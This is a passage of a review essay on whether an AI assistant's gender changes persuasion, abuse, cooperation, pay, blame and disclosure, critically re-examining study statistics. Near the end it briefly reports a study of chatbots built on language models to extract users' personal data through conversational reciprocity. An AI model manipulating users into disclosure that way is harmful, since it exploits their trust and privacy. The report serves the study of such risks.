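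The penalty is still plausible because Videira and DeAndrea found something similar with a different task and measure. A good follow-up would specify the prediction in advance, assign the agent's position at random and recruit enough people to detect a small interaction.

### Old positive findings and new nulls

Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg measured an effect of 0.59 standard deviations for competence. If the gender of a voice affected persuasion by a similar amount, Busby's team would almost certainly have detected it, because the effect would have been about ten times their margin of error.

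The margin of 0.06 is only a rough guide to their precision. It assumes a simple comparison of two equal groups, and measuring opinions before the call as well as after should make it narrower. But it also treats the voices within each gender as interchangeable. There were only 14 voices, so if some were much more persuasive than others, the true margin is wider.

A null result of this size also doesn't rule out a small effect. On an evenly divided issue, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations would move about two people in a hundred across the midpoint. That might matter to a campaign that telephones a million voters, but not to someone choosing a voice for a kitchen speaker.

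It is unclear how far a result about persuasion applies to trust. Most of the older positive findings come from ratings, and people may well rate a male voice as more competent without giving its arguments more weight. Participants in Busby's experiment also heard arguments about familiar political issues, on which they already had opinions. The voice could matter more to someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar drug, because they have less knowledge to judge the answer by. Goodman's results suggest that the voice doesn't matter much even then, but they come from only four voices and imaginary symptoms.

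For now, the large experiment deserves more weight than the small ones on whether male or female voices are more convincing in general, and it indicates that any difference is too small to matter to designers. Whether a voice needs to suit the task is less settled. Researchers could test this by combining the best features of these studies: several thousand people, a dozen or more voices, advice on both stereotypically male and stereotypically female subjects, and a real decision that shows whether people followed the advice.

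## Whether female assistants attract more abuse

In the few studies that compare chatbots presented as women with those presented as men, people directed more sexual remarks and swearing at the female ones. But most of these studies are old, and users often chose which chatbot to talk to, so the difference may partly reflect what they were looking for. Estimates of how often abuse occurs are even less reliable. The most alarming one, that up to half of all exchanges with machines are abusive, probably comes from a remark in an interview.

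Abuse here means insults, sexual remarks and threats directed at an assistant. A high rate of abuse wouldn't show that gender causes it, because people might swear just as much at a bad chatbot with a man's name. Abuse could also be rare overall and still be directed almost entirely at female assistants.

### What researchers count

Even experts disagree about which messages are abusive. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had eight gender studies students rate 6,837 messages that people had sent to three chatbots, with at least three students rating each message. For 27% of the messages, at least one student gave a rating in the abusive range, but only 20% of all ratings were in that range. Students disagreed, for example, about whether "wtf" was abuse or surprise. They were all in their early twenties and had similar training, so a more varied group would probably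 have disagreed more.

The rate also depends on whether researchers count messages, conversations or people. Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering (2008), in *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom*, studied pupils aged 14 and 15 who could ask a chatbot for help with a geography assignment. The chatbot, Joan, appeared as a woman in formal clothes. On the first day, pupils made 19 sexually explicit comments, which one can express as very different percentages:

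| What one counts | Share that was sexually explicit |
|---|---|
| All exchanges with Joan | 19 of 251 (8%) |
| Social comments to Joan | 19 of 92 (21%) |
| Pupils who made at least one such comment | 11 of 25 (44%) |

Someone who wanted to show that abuse is common could quote 44%, and someone who wanted to play it down could quote 8%.

### Where the best-known figures come from

According to UNESCO's 2019 report, at least 5% of interactions with voice assistants are sexually explicit. The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias* traces this figure to Robin Labs, a company that develops digital assistants. The figure leaves out insults and threats that aren't sexual, and it may include requests for dirty jokes, which are explicit but not necessarily abusive.

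The claim about "up to 50%" of exchanges has much weaker support. Vijeyarasa's UTS article attributes it to a 2025 study, and Carroll, in *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, identifies the journal as the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*. The study appears to be Gupta and Chhabria's *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures* (2026), which came out online before its print issue. Its abstract describes an argument about AI in sex work and care work and includes no count of abusive conversations.

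A likely origin is Emerj's *Calling Siri Names?*, an interview with Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist at Missouri State University who studies how people mistreat chatbots. Brahnam estimates that 10% to 50% of interactions are abusive, but defines abuse to include any misuse of the interface, such as treating a teaching chatbot as something other than a teacher. By that definition, pupils abused Joan in nearly all of their 745 exchanges over two days, because only 38 concerned the assignment. Many of the others were harmless, such as questions about Joan's favourite colour.

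The interview probably took place in 2015, when *Can Abuse of AI Agents Shape The Future of Human Computer Interaction?* (Faggella, 2015) gave what seems to be another account of it. *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience* (Siegel) later repeated Brahnam's range without the definition. If the 50% did come from Brahnam, a loose estimate of all kinds of misuse has been presented as a finding about verbal abuse.

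Vijeyarasa also cites a 2020 study for a range of 10% to 44%. The top of that range matches the share of pupils who made explicit comments to Joan on the first day. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 44% refers to 11 teenagers in two classes rather than to a share of conversations.

### Better estimates

Records of real conversations suggest that abuse is fairly common on chatbots that will talk about anything. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) found something offensive in more than 10% of conversations with a chatbot that people reached through Alexa. Veletsianos and colleagues cite an earlier study by De Angeli and Brahnam in which about 11% of conversations were about hard-core sex. *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt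 and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of users who behave aggressively at about 10%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first two cover different kinds of conversation and the third covers users.

One of the three chatbots in *ConvAbuse*, CarbonBot, was designed to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for their flights. Only 6.7% of the ratings of messages people sent to it were in the abusive range. The researchers rated all of these messages. For the other two chatbots, they deliberately looked for conversations that contained offensive words, so the figures of 21% and 27% are too high to use as general rates.

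A large company's totals can make abuse sound more common than it is. The Brazilian bank Bradesco said that its female assistant BIA received about 95,000 offensive or sexually harassing messages in 2020, which Vijeyarasa cites as an example of how "staggering" the problem can be. But Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025), in *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*, also report that BIA had handled more than 800 million interactions since 2016. That is roughly 160 million a year, so about 0.06% of interactions were abusive.

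This calculation is rough because BIA's traffic probably varied from year to year and the bank may have missed a lot of abuse. Still, the rate is so far below 10% that an assistant's purpose probably matters a great deal. People usually contact a bank because they need something done, and the bank often knows who they are.

### Comparing male, female and neutral chatbots

Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) made one of the broadest comparisons in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, analysing records of conversations with nine chatbots. Three appeared as men, three as women and one as a robot, and the other two had a gender but no body. To measure abuse, the researchers compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms.

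Users gave the female chatbots more sexual attention, swore at them more, and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. Gender affected the style of the conversations more than their topics. Gendered chatbots also made users less inhibited in general, which gives some support to the case for neutral assistants.

Vijeyarasa also cites percentages from what the article describes as a 2023 experiment. About 18% of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male agent and 2% for a robot without a gender. The article doesn't give the number of interactions, and if it was small, the gap between the female and male agents could easily be chance. With 100 interactions per agent, that eight-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. With 1,000 per agent, the margin would be about three points.

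Self-selection is a problem for any study of chatbots that people find for themselves, however many conversations it includes. Suppose 1,000 people visit a website with one male and one female chatbot, and 100 of them want to talk about sex. If 80 of those choose the female chatbot and everyone else splits evenly, 15% of the female chatbot's conversations will be about sex, compared with 4% of the male one's, even though neither chatbot has changed how anybody behaves.

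This distinction matters for the claim that a woman's voice encourages people to be abusive. If the female chatbot attracts people who already want a sexual conversation, making it male might only send them to another website. A company choosing a persona might not care about the distinction, because its female assistant would get more sexual messages either way.

Word counts can also exaggerate the difference. English has many sexual insults that people use mainly against women, so counting them may catch more of the abuse aimed at a female chatbot than of equally hostile abuse aimed at a male one. The pupils who talked to Joan, a female chatbot, often used such insults. Veletsianos and colleagues couldn't tell which pupils were boys, and wondered whether a male chatbot would have received as much abuse.

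Evidence about neutral agents also conflicts. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) describes a study by Silvervarg and colleagues in which an androgynous-looking agent received less abuse than a female one but more than a male one. In the figures Vijeyarasa cites, the robot received the least sexual attention. Perhaps people were less interested in flirting with the robot because it looked like a machine, rather than because it was gender-neutral. A company that wanted to reduce abuse would need to know which feature mattered to choose between a neutral human voice and an obviously robotic one.

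### A comparison without a male chatbot

*ConvAbuse* has more recent data than Brahnam and De Angeli's study. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse in its sample and sexism another 19%, while attacks on the chatbots' intelligence made up 12%. The chatbot was the target of 92% of the abuse, whereas people on Twitter mostly abuse third parties.

Alana, a chatbot with a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than CarbonBot or a version of ELIZA, a simple imitation of a psychotherapist. CarbonBot had no obvious gender, and ELIZA had a female name but communicated only in text. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a woman's name alone may not be enough to evoke strong stereotypes.

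That is possible, but the three chatbots also differed in almost every other way. Alana made small talk with Alexa users in 2017 and 2018, while the ELIZA conversations took place between 2002 and 2007. Someone at home with a talking device that offers to chat has more reason to try a sexual remark than someone reading about carbon offsets. CarbonBot also told people it would record their conversations for research, which may have made them more careful. Since none of the three chatbots was male, the study can't show that people abuse female chatbots more than male ones.

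A better study could use the setup of Amazon's Alexa Prize, the university competition for which researchers built Alana. When users said "let's chat", Alexa connected them to a randomly chosen chatbot, so they couldn't pick one that appealed to them. If a team also randomly gave its chatbot a male or female voice and kept everything else the same, any large difference in abuse would be due to the voice.

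This would be worth doing with a current language model, because the older results may not apply. Many earlier chatbots followed simple scripts and often misunderstood people. A language model gives users less reason to get angry, but it can hold a much more convincing sexual conversation if its developer allows it. Gender can still affect how people treat newer agents in other ways. For example, Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* reports that people exploited AI agents labelled female more than humans with the same label.

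### Frustration and anonymity

Some abuse has little to do with gender. Siegel, who used to answer customers' questions online, recalls that customers sometimes swore at the staff because they mistook them for chatbots. Shouting at an automated telephone line can also be sensible, since it sometimes gets the caller through to a person sooner.

Much of the abuse of Joan, however, looks more like teenagers testing what they could get a machine to say than like frustration. The chatbot was nearly useless for the assignment, and when one pupil asked how to get a map overlay, it replied, "Try telling them your feelings." Yet pupils reacted rudely to only 7.9% of its unhelpful answers about the assignment. Most pupils gave up asking or changed the subject.

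They also had good reason to think they wouldn't get caught, because their teachers couldn't see the conversations. Veletsianos and colleagues suggest telling pupils that teachers will receive transcripts, and giving the chatbot a title such as "Dr." to make it seem more authoritative, but they didn't test either idea. Making users identifiable would probably reduce abuse of both male and female chatbots, but it would also discourage people from asking legitimate but embarrassing questions.

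### What assistants said to insults

In 2017 Leah Fessler tested four assistants for the news site Quartz by sending them sexual remarks and insults. Siri answered "Who's your daddy?" with "You are", according to TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*. Alexa responded to "You're hot" with "That's nice of you to say". Google Home often said it didn't understand. Siegel thinks this may have been a limitation of a newer product or a deliberate choice not to engage.

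Apple later dropped Siri's playful reply to insults, and Amazon had Alexa disengage from harassment. Dezeen reported in 2019 that Kasisto's banking chatbot, Kai, described itself as a genderless robot and told users to stop harassing it.

Fessler wanted assistants to be much firmer, and proposed the reply "Your sexual harassment is unacceptable and I won't tolerate it", followed by a link to advice. Siegel liked the idea but doubted that a company would risk making its customers so uncomfortable.

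In April 2021, the bank Bradesco replaced its assistant BIA's submissive replies to abuse with rebukes such as "These words cannot be used with me or anyone else", and promoted the change on prime-time television. By June, the campaign video had 168 million views on YouTube and more than 44,000 dislikes. Beatrys and Peruzzo analysed the video's 500 most-liked comments and found a lot of hostility. One commenter praised Siri for not whining and threatened to close their account. Others accused the bank of using feminism as marketing while ignoring the harassment of its human staff.

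The most-liked comments on a controversial video show that rebukes can be unpopular, but not whether people who received one became more or less abusive. The comments are also about an advertisement rather than a conversation with BIA, and they aren't a fair sample of the views of a bank's customers.

### Which replies reduce abuse

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked people recruited online to rate different replies to abuse. According to Li and colleagues' summary, polite refusals seemed the most appropriate. But the raters were judging replies to other people's abuse. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser call the research on replies inconclusive because it hadn't used live systems and real users.

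Li and colleagues ran the missing experiment on their own Alexa Prize chatbot between May and August 2020. When a user said something clearly offensive, the software chose a type of reply at random and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then checked whether the user said anything else offensive. They collected 13,276 offensive conversations, and these are the results for six of the eight types of reply:

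| Type of reply | Example | Conversations | Offended again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 92% |
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95% |
| Refusal and new topic | The refusal, then a question about music | 1,759 | 47% |
| Rebuke and new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then the question | 1,859 | 47% |
| Sympathy and new topic | "Sorry to disappoint", then the question | 1,814 | 43% |
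| Refusal with the user's name and new topic | The refusal, the name, then the question | 860 | 41% |

Changing the subject halved the share of users who offended again. Those who did usually offended in their next turn after a plain refusal, but took about seven turns on average when the refusal came with a new topic. The reply that raters had found most appropriate in the earlier study was therefore similar to the one that did almost nothing to stop abuse in this experiment.

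The advantages of expressing sympathy and using the user's name are less certain. Sympathy reduced repeat offences by about 3.5 percentage points compared with refusing and changing the subject, but that result might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The chatbot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who give their names may differ from those who don't.

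UNESCO wanted assistants to discourage insults, while Lima and Morisseau feared that telling users off would make the abuse worse. In the experiment, neither effect appeared. The rebuke did about as well as the refusal when both came with a new topic, and the margin of error for the difference was about three points. A company could therefore have its assistant object to an insult without provoking noticeably more abuse, provided the assistant then changes the subject. The experiment didn't test a rebuke on its own, and its wording was much milder than Fessler's.

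This is good evidence that a reply can reduce abuse later in the same conversation, but the study didn't follow users into later conversations, so the effect may not have lasted. Li and colleagues were also uneasy about recommending that assistants simply change the subject. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual and Alexa's default voice was female, so they worried that users might conclude that nobody objects to such remarks in real life either. Since every reply came from the same assistant, the experiment can't show whether a male voice would have received fewer offensive remarks.

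### Rules against abusing machines

Some researchers called for rules against abusing machines long before language models existed. The main argument for such rules in De Angeli (2009), *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, is Whitby's claim that violence towards humanlike machines may desensitise the people who commit it. Dix argued that machines which encourage bad behaviour damage our moral sense. Thimbleby thought this was sentimental and saw no urgent need to change professional codes, adding that rough treatment can help engineers test a machine. De Angeli thought the abuse matters only if it may eventually harm the user, which she believed was a real risk.

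Anthropic's rules are based on a different concern, that its models might matter morally, though the company says this is highly uncertain. In 2025 it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. According to Business Standard's report that month, the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research.

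These rules don't depend on gender. If the bank in the earlier example used a Claude model, sustained cruelty to Clara would break the rule just as much as it would to Marcus. But most of the abuse in the studies above, such as a single crude remark or a burst of swearing, would probably fall well short of the threshold. And ending a conversation stops the abuse only until the user starts another.

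Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", because teaching models that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. This is an objection to Anthropic's reason for the rules and to training models to believe it. It doesn't affect Whitby's argument, which would justify a ban on cruelty even if machines could not suffer, provided that abusing them makes people treat one another worse.

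## Whether people cooperate with, pay and blame gendered agents differently

People can treat male and female machines unequally without being rude to them. In recent experiments, people cooperated more with AI agents labelled female than with those labelled male, but gave a female avatar less money than a male one for the same work. In another experiment, people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones for withholding a prize. However, the difference in cooperation is largely a bias against male agents, and the difference in how people judged managers disappeared when some of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, so these results don't show a general bias against female machines.

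### Greed and fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Players earned points worth real money. Each player scored 70 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, that player scored 100 and the other got the lowest possible score.

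A player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they would each get if both cooperated.

People defect for different reasons. A player who expects the partner to cooperate may defect out of greed, to score 100 instead of 70. A player who expects the partner to defect may do the same out of fear of ending up with the worst score. The moves look identical, so the researchers also asked players to predict what their partner would do:

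| | Expects partner to cooperate | Expects partner to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Mutual benefit | Unconditional cooperation |
| **Defects** | Exploitation | Distrust |

"Distrust" is a slightly generous name for the last combination, because it includes selfish players who would have defected anyway.

Each of the 402 participants, all adults in Britain, played ten rounds with ten different partners. In eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or an AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The partners did not exist, and software picked their moves at random, so any difference in how participants treated them came from the labels.

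### More cooperation and more exploitation

Here is what participants did per 100 encounters with each kind of partner, counting humans and AIs together:

| | Female label | Male label |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59 | 40 |
| Exploited the partner | 20 | 11 |
| Defected out of distrust | 21 | 49 |

People cooperated more with partners labelled female than with those labelled male, but they also exploited them more. The female label came with 19 more acts of cooperation and 9 more of exploitation, offset by 28 fewer defections out of distrust.

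By definition, a player can only exploit a partner they expect to cooperate. The paper's percentages imply that participants expected cooperation from about 73 in 100 female partners and 40 in 100 male ones. They exploited 20 of those 73 and 11 of those 40, which is about 28% in both cases. So participants who expected cooperation were no more likely to exploit a woman than a man, and they exploited women more often overall because they expected women to cooperate more often.

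Bazazi and colleagues instead report exploitation as a share of all defections, which was 49% against female partners and 18% against male ones. These figures are accurate, but they make people sound much greedier towards women than they were. Participants exploited partners labelled non-binary about 22 times in 100, slightly more often than female ones. The researchers point out that the male label was the unusual one.

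The calculation assumes that people's predictions reflect what they really expected. Somebody who wants to defect might predict that the partner will defect too, to make their own choice look less selfish. If people did this more with male partners, the calculation would understate how much they exploited men.

The researchers consider the expectations justified because women tend to cooperate more than men when they know their partner's gender. In this experiment, women cooperated in about 52% of rounds and men in about 45%. Participants were right that women would cooperate more, but they expected a gap of 33 points rather than 7.

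### AI partners on their own

The pattern was similar when participants thought they were playing with an AI. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| Partner | Female | Male | Non-binary | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.2 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| AI | 55.0 | 40.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |

Labelling an AI female rather than male raised cooperation with it by about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Among women, 61% cooperated with the female-labelled AI and 44% with the male-labelled one, and among men the figures were 48% and 36%.

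It is less clear whether people treat a female AI worse than they treat a woman. Cooperation was 7 points lower with the AI (p = 0.038), but this was the only significant result among four such comparisons, and a test of all the groups together found no difference between humans and AIs. There is firmer evidence that motives differ, as exploitation made up 41% of defections against AIs of all genders and 30% of those against humans. It was most common with female AIs, since the "female" and "AI" labels both increased it.

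The paper's abstract also states that people distrusted male-labelled AIs more than they distrusted men, but its results section reports that they distrusted male humans most often. Trinity College Dublin's press release, *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), more cautiously describes distrust of the two as comparable.

The instructions may have exaggerated the effect of the labels. Participants read that each bot had learned by watching people play and had then identified with a gender based on its experience of the game. A sensible player could take "female" as a clue to how the bot had learned to play, whereas users can't infer anything similar about Alexa's software from its voice. Seeing all the labels within minutes probably also drew participants' attention to the differences between them.

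### Johan and Johanna

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick reported that people paid a female AI assistant "10.25 percent less" than a male one. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes the study, in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants, then divided real money between themselves and the assistants. The assistants were an ordinary chatbot, a faceless desktop robot and a humanlike avatar that sat beside the participants. The avatar was either a male version called Johan or a female version called Johanna, and both ran on the same technology.

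Journalists have described that percentage inconsistently. Landymore and Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) say Johanna received that much less than Johan, while Bhutia (2026), in *AI Gender Bias*, says Johan earned 10.25% more than Johanna. Neither seems right, given the amounts Loupia (2026) reports in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*. People had 4 Swiss francs to divide, and gave Johanna 42 centimes less on average. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of either agent's pay, that agent would have received 4.10 francs, which is more than there was to share.

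The figure is almost certainly a percentage of the 4 francs, so the difference in pay is larger than reported in headlines. If Johan received half the money, for example, Johanna received 21% less than he did.

A gap of 42 centimes could be due to chance if people's decisions varied enough. According to Loupia, 93 people worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.29 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was one franc, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 13 to 71 centimes. The gap would not be statistically significant if the standard deviation were above about 1.47 francs, but that would require many people to give nearly everything or nearly nothing. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the researchers also measured other things, such as trust, and each extra measure makes it more likely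 that at least one difference appears by chance.

A more serious problem is that the study seems to have used only one male and one female avatar. Participants found Johanna less humanlike than Johan, which is the opposite of what Borau and colleagues found with other bots. Participants also paid the humanlike assistants more than the chatbot and the robot. If Johanna was a less convincing avatar for reasons unrelated to gender, people might have paid it less for that reason, or they might have found it less convincing because it was female. Researchers could separate these explanations by using several avatars of each gender and matching them for how human they look.

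Participants denied that any of this affected them. They told interviewers that they preferred assistants that were clearly not human and, according to Bhutia, that they didn't care about gender. People in the 1997 tutoring experiment similarly denied being affected, so asking users whether an assistant's gender matters to them is probably a poor way to find out.

Novelty may have influenced the payments too. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes an earlier study with an agent that was also called Johan or Johanna and had distinctive facial features, a human physique and clothes. People reacted to it with surprise and amazement, which the researchers attributed partly to the novelty of meeting such an agent in a virtual workspace. People who were used to working with the agent might divide the money differently.

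### Why the money and the game disagree

When a person divides 4 francs with an assistant, the assistant can't do anything to them, so distrust plays no part in the decision. This makes the payments a more direct measure of generosity than the Prisoner's Dilemma. People gave less to the female agent, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, those who expected their partner to cooperate exploited female and male partners at the same rate.

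The setting might explain the difference. Participants in Limerick's study were rewarding office work and may have applied the same assumptions about women's pay that they would apply to colleagues, whereas Bazazi's participants had no work to reward. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have used both tasks with the same agents.

The gender gap is easier to judge when compared with the gap between players presented as AI and those presented as human. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of three that mixed humans and AIs. Players presented as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those presented as human.

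Other players left the AIs out of agreements more often and gave worse terms to those they included, even when the AI was described as acting for a human. If people also give worse terms to agents with female names, a person who sends such an agent to negotiate could lose money because of its persona.

### Managers who withhold a prize

AI agents also make decisions about people, who may blame them for the results. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put 556 American adults into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. They told each team that a manager would give the best player an extra £0.50. The manager was presented as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. In fact there was no manager, and software chose the winner at random. Participants then rated the manager's trustworthiness,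 competence and fairness, and their own willingness to work with a similar manager, from 0 to 10.

Before the game, participants showed little preference for either gender. Afterwards, winners rated their managers higher than losers did. Male managers' ratings rose more when they awarded the prize, and female AI managers' ratings fell most when they withheld it.

The detailed results suggest a different emphasis. This table shows how women who didn't win rated their manager's fairness, compared with women who won the prize from a male human manager, after adjusting for age, education and earlier opinions:

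| Manager's gender | AI manager | Human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Female | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Unspecified | −3.6 | −2.3 |
| Male | −1.3 | −1.6 |

These women judged an AI manager of unspecified gender as harshly as a female one. The male AI manager was again the exception, and they blamed it less. Cui and Yasseri suggest that designers explore gender-neutral AI managers, but on these figures, women would not have seen a female AI manager as any fairer if its gender had been removed.

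The analysis included about 246 women, so roughly 27 lost under each kind of manager, and the margin of error for comparing two of these groups is about 1.5 points. The 2.1-point gap between female and male AI managers is larger than that, but it is one of many comparisons across four ratings and participants of both genders.

How people rated their own work also affected whom they blamed. For each point by which a woman who lost rated her contribution above her teammates', her rating of the manager's fairness fell by 0.75 points if the manager was human and 0.44 points if it was an AI.

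### A larger test, with and without faces

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, repeated the robber task with only AI managers in two preregistered experiments with 2,505 people. In the experiment without pictures, 1,157 participants read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager". The description presented the manager either as a confident problem-solver or as sometimes struggling with complex problems.

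The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, whether or not people won. About 780 participants lost, roughly 260 per gender label, so the margin of error for comparing two labels in this group is about 0.17 standard deviations. Among women in the earlier study, the gap between female and male AI managers was about 0.75 standard deviations, and an effect near that size should have been obvious here.

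The descriptions might explain why the effect vanished, although the earlier result may also have been due to chance. Participants who knew something about a manager's ability may have had less reason to rely on its gender, and losers did give better ratings to the managers described as competent. If the descriptions did remove the effect, a company could prevent the bias with little effort by telling people what its system is good at.

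For the experiment with faces, 152 people first looked at pairs of blurry variations on one face and chose which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. The researchers averaged these choices to make a typical face for each description. Another 1,348 people then played the game with one of these faces as their manager. This time, people who saw their manager as feminine rated it more competent and trustworthy than those who saw theirs as masculine, mainly when they had won the prize. The researchers had predicted a bias against female managers.

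This advantage was small. Perceived gender accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either rating, compared with about 6% to 7% for winning or losing. It also isn't clear that the face caused the advantage. Participants disagreed about which faces looked feminine, so the researchers grouped participants by the gender they perceived instead of the face they had been randomly assigned. The researchers asked about femininity at the end of the experiment, and participants who had just won money might have seen the face as friendlier and therefore more feminine.

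### Assistants that make mistakes

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, 40 people used assistants that made errors and then either apologised or offered compensation. Participants found the apologetic assistants warmer. Men preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one, as Cui and Yasseri note in their review.

Men also interrupted the assistants more than women did when errors occurred, whatever gender the voice seemed to have. This is evidence of a difference between male and female users, but it doesn't suggest that people interrupt female assistants more. The men's preference for a feminine apology does depend on the voice, but they were only some of the 40 participants, too few to establish much.

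If men are more satisfied when a feminine voice apologises, a company could use one to improve the ratings of an unreliable product without fixing it, which would be bad for its customers. This preference also fits a stereotype that worries critics of female assistants, in which a woman smooths things over after something goes wrong.

### Labels, voices and bodies

The experiments don't show that richer gender cues, such as a body rather than a label, have stronger effects. A one-word label had a large effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while pronouns had none in Han's experiment. Humanlike bodies and faces produced differences in opposite directions, with people paying the male avatar more but rating feminine-looking managers higher.

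The type of decision may matter more than the type of cue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have to predict what a stranger will do, and the gender label is almost the only information they have. A manager's team learns whether it won, and Han's participants could also read about the manager's competence. People may rely on gender mostly when they have no better information. If so, gender would affect behaviour less with everyday assistants, whose users soon learn how reliable they are, than with an agent that negotiates with strangers.

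The largest gap in this research is the lack of studies that use voices. The study of errors is the only one here that did, although most of the public argument is about voice. The telephone experiment with 4,300 people found that an AI's voice made no meaningful difference to persuasion, but persuading someone is very different from getting them to share money.

### What would count as a replication

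Han's experiment with text is the closest to a replication of any of these findings, and it didn't reproduce the bias against female AI managers. The experiment with faces doesn't support that finding either, because it found a difference in the opposite direction. If researchers counted any effect of gender as a success, almost every result would confirm the theory.

Researchers replicating the Prisoner's Dilemma result should predict in advance both that people will expect more cooperation from female-labelled AIs and that the rate of exploitation will be about the same once people expect cooperation. Each participant should meet only one partner, so that nobody notices the labels changing, and should not be told the story about how the bots acquired their genders. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 11% exploitation, researchers would need about 260 participants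 per label.

Detecting the pay gap would take about 90 people per group if the true gap is 42 centimes and the standard deviation is one franc. But first studies often overestimate effects, and detecting a gap of 21 centimes would take about 360 people per group. Using several avatars of each gender would matter at least as much as recruiting more people.

The replications should also come from other laboratories. Taha Yasseri co-wrote the Prisoner's Dilemma study and both studies of AI managers, and the three share some methods, including recruiting through the same website. It is a good sign that the group published a large null result that undercuts its own earlier paper, but another team might make different choices about the labels, the instructions and the analysis. It could also have people play repeatedly with the same agent, since all the games so far were too brief for participants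 to find out whether the agent deserved their trust.

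## Whether gender affects what people disclose

People seem to tell a machine about as much whether it sounds like a man or a woman. In an experiment with almost 1,400 people, the gender of the voice made no detectable difference to what they admitted about drugs, sex and money. A more recent study recommends female voices for calls to new mothers, but its results hardly support this. What a chatbot reveals about itself probably affects disclosure more than its gender does.

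### Why disclosure matters

Disclosure means telling an assistant personal or sensitive information. In health care, people often have to do this to get help. A new mother who hides her anxiety from the hospital, for example, is unlikely to get treatment for it. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender and Self-Disclosure*, explain that patients withhold information because they fear exposing something private or want to make a good impression.

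But people can also share more than they meant to. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes chatbots built on language models to extract personal data. These chatbots got significantly more of it from users. The most effective ones used reciprocity, the ordinary give and take of conversation, and users barely noticed the risk.

People who speak to an assistant also reveal information they don't state. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) reports that language models that process audio can detect a user's gender from their voice, and that this creates new ways for the models to discriminate.

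### Competing predictions

If people see women as warmer, everyone should disclose more to an assistant with a female voice. Alternatively, people may disclose more to an assistant whose voice matches their own gender.

People don't always choose a human interviewer of their own gender. *Does Voice Matter?* (Couper, Singer and Tourangeau, 2004) cites a telephone survey about sexual behaviour that let some people choose their interviewer's gender. Of those who made a choice, 94% of the women and 55% of the men chose a woman.

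A third prediction is that people disclose most to whatever seems least human, because a machine won't judge them. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a related belief, the "machine heuristic", that machines handle information more securely than people do. If the prediction is right, any gender cue could reduce disclosure by making the machine seem more human.

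### Calls to new mothers

Chinese hospitals usually phone women within two weeks of discharge after childbirth. Sun's team tested how an AI should make these calls. The participants were women aged 18 to 45 who had given birth in the past two years. Their number is 395 in the abstract but 385 in the results section, and 385 fits the reported statistics.

Each woman heard one of six recordings, about 80 seconds long, in a synthetic Mandarin voice at either 120 hertz (male) or 210 hertz (female). The assistant only asked questions, added some facts, or expressed its own feelings and opinions. The women replied briefly after each part. They then used seven-point scales to rate the assistant, the risks and benefits of sharing information, and their own willingness to share it.

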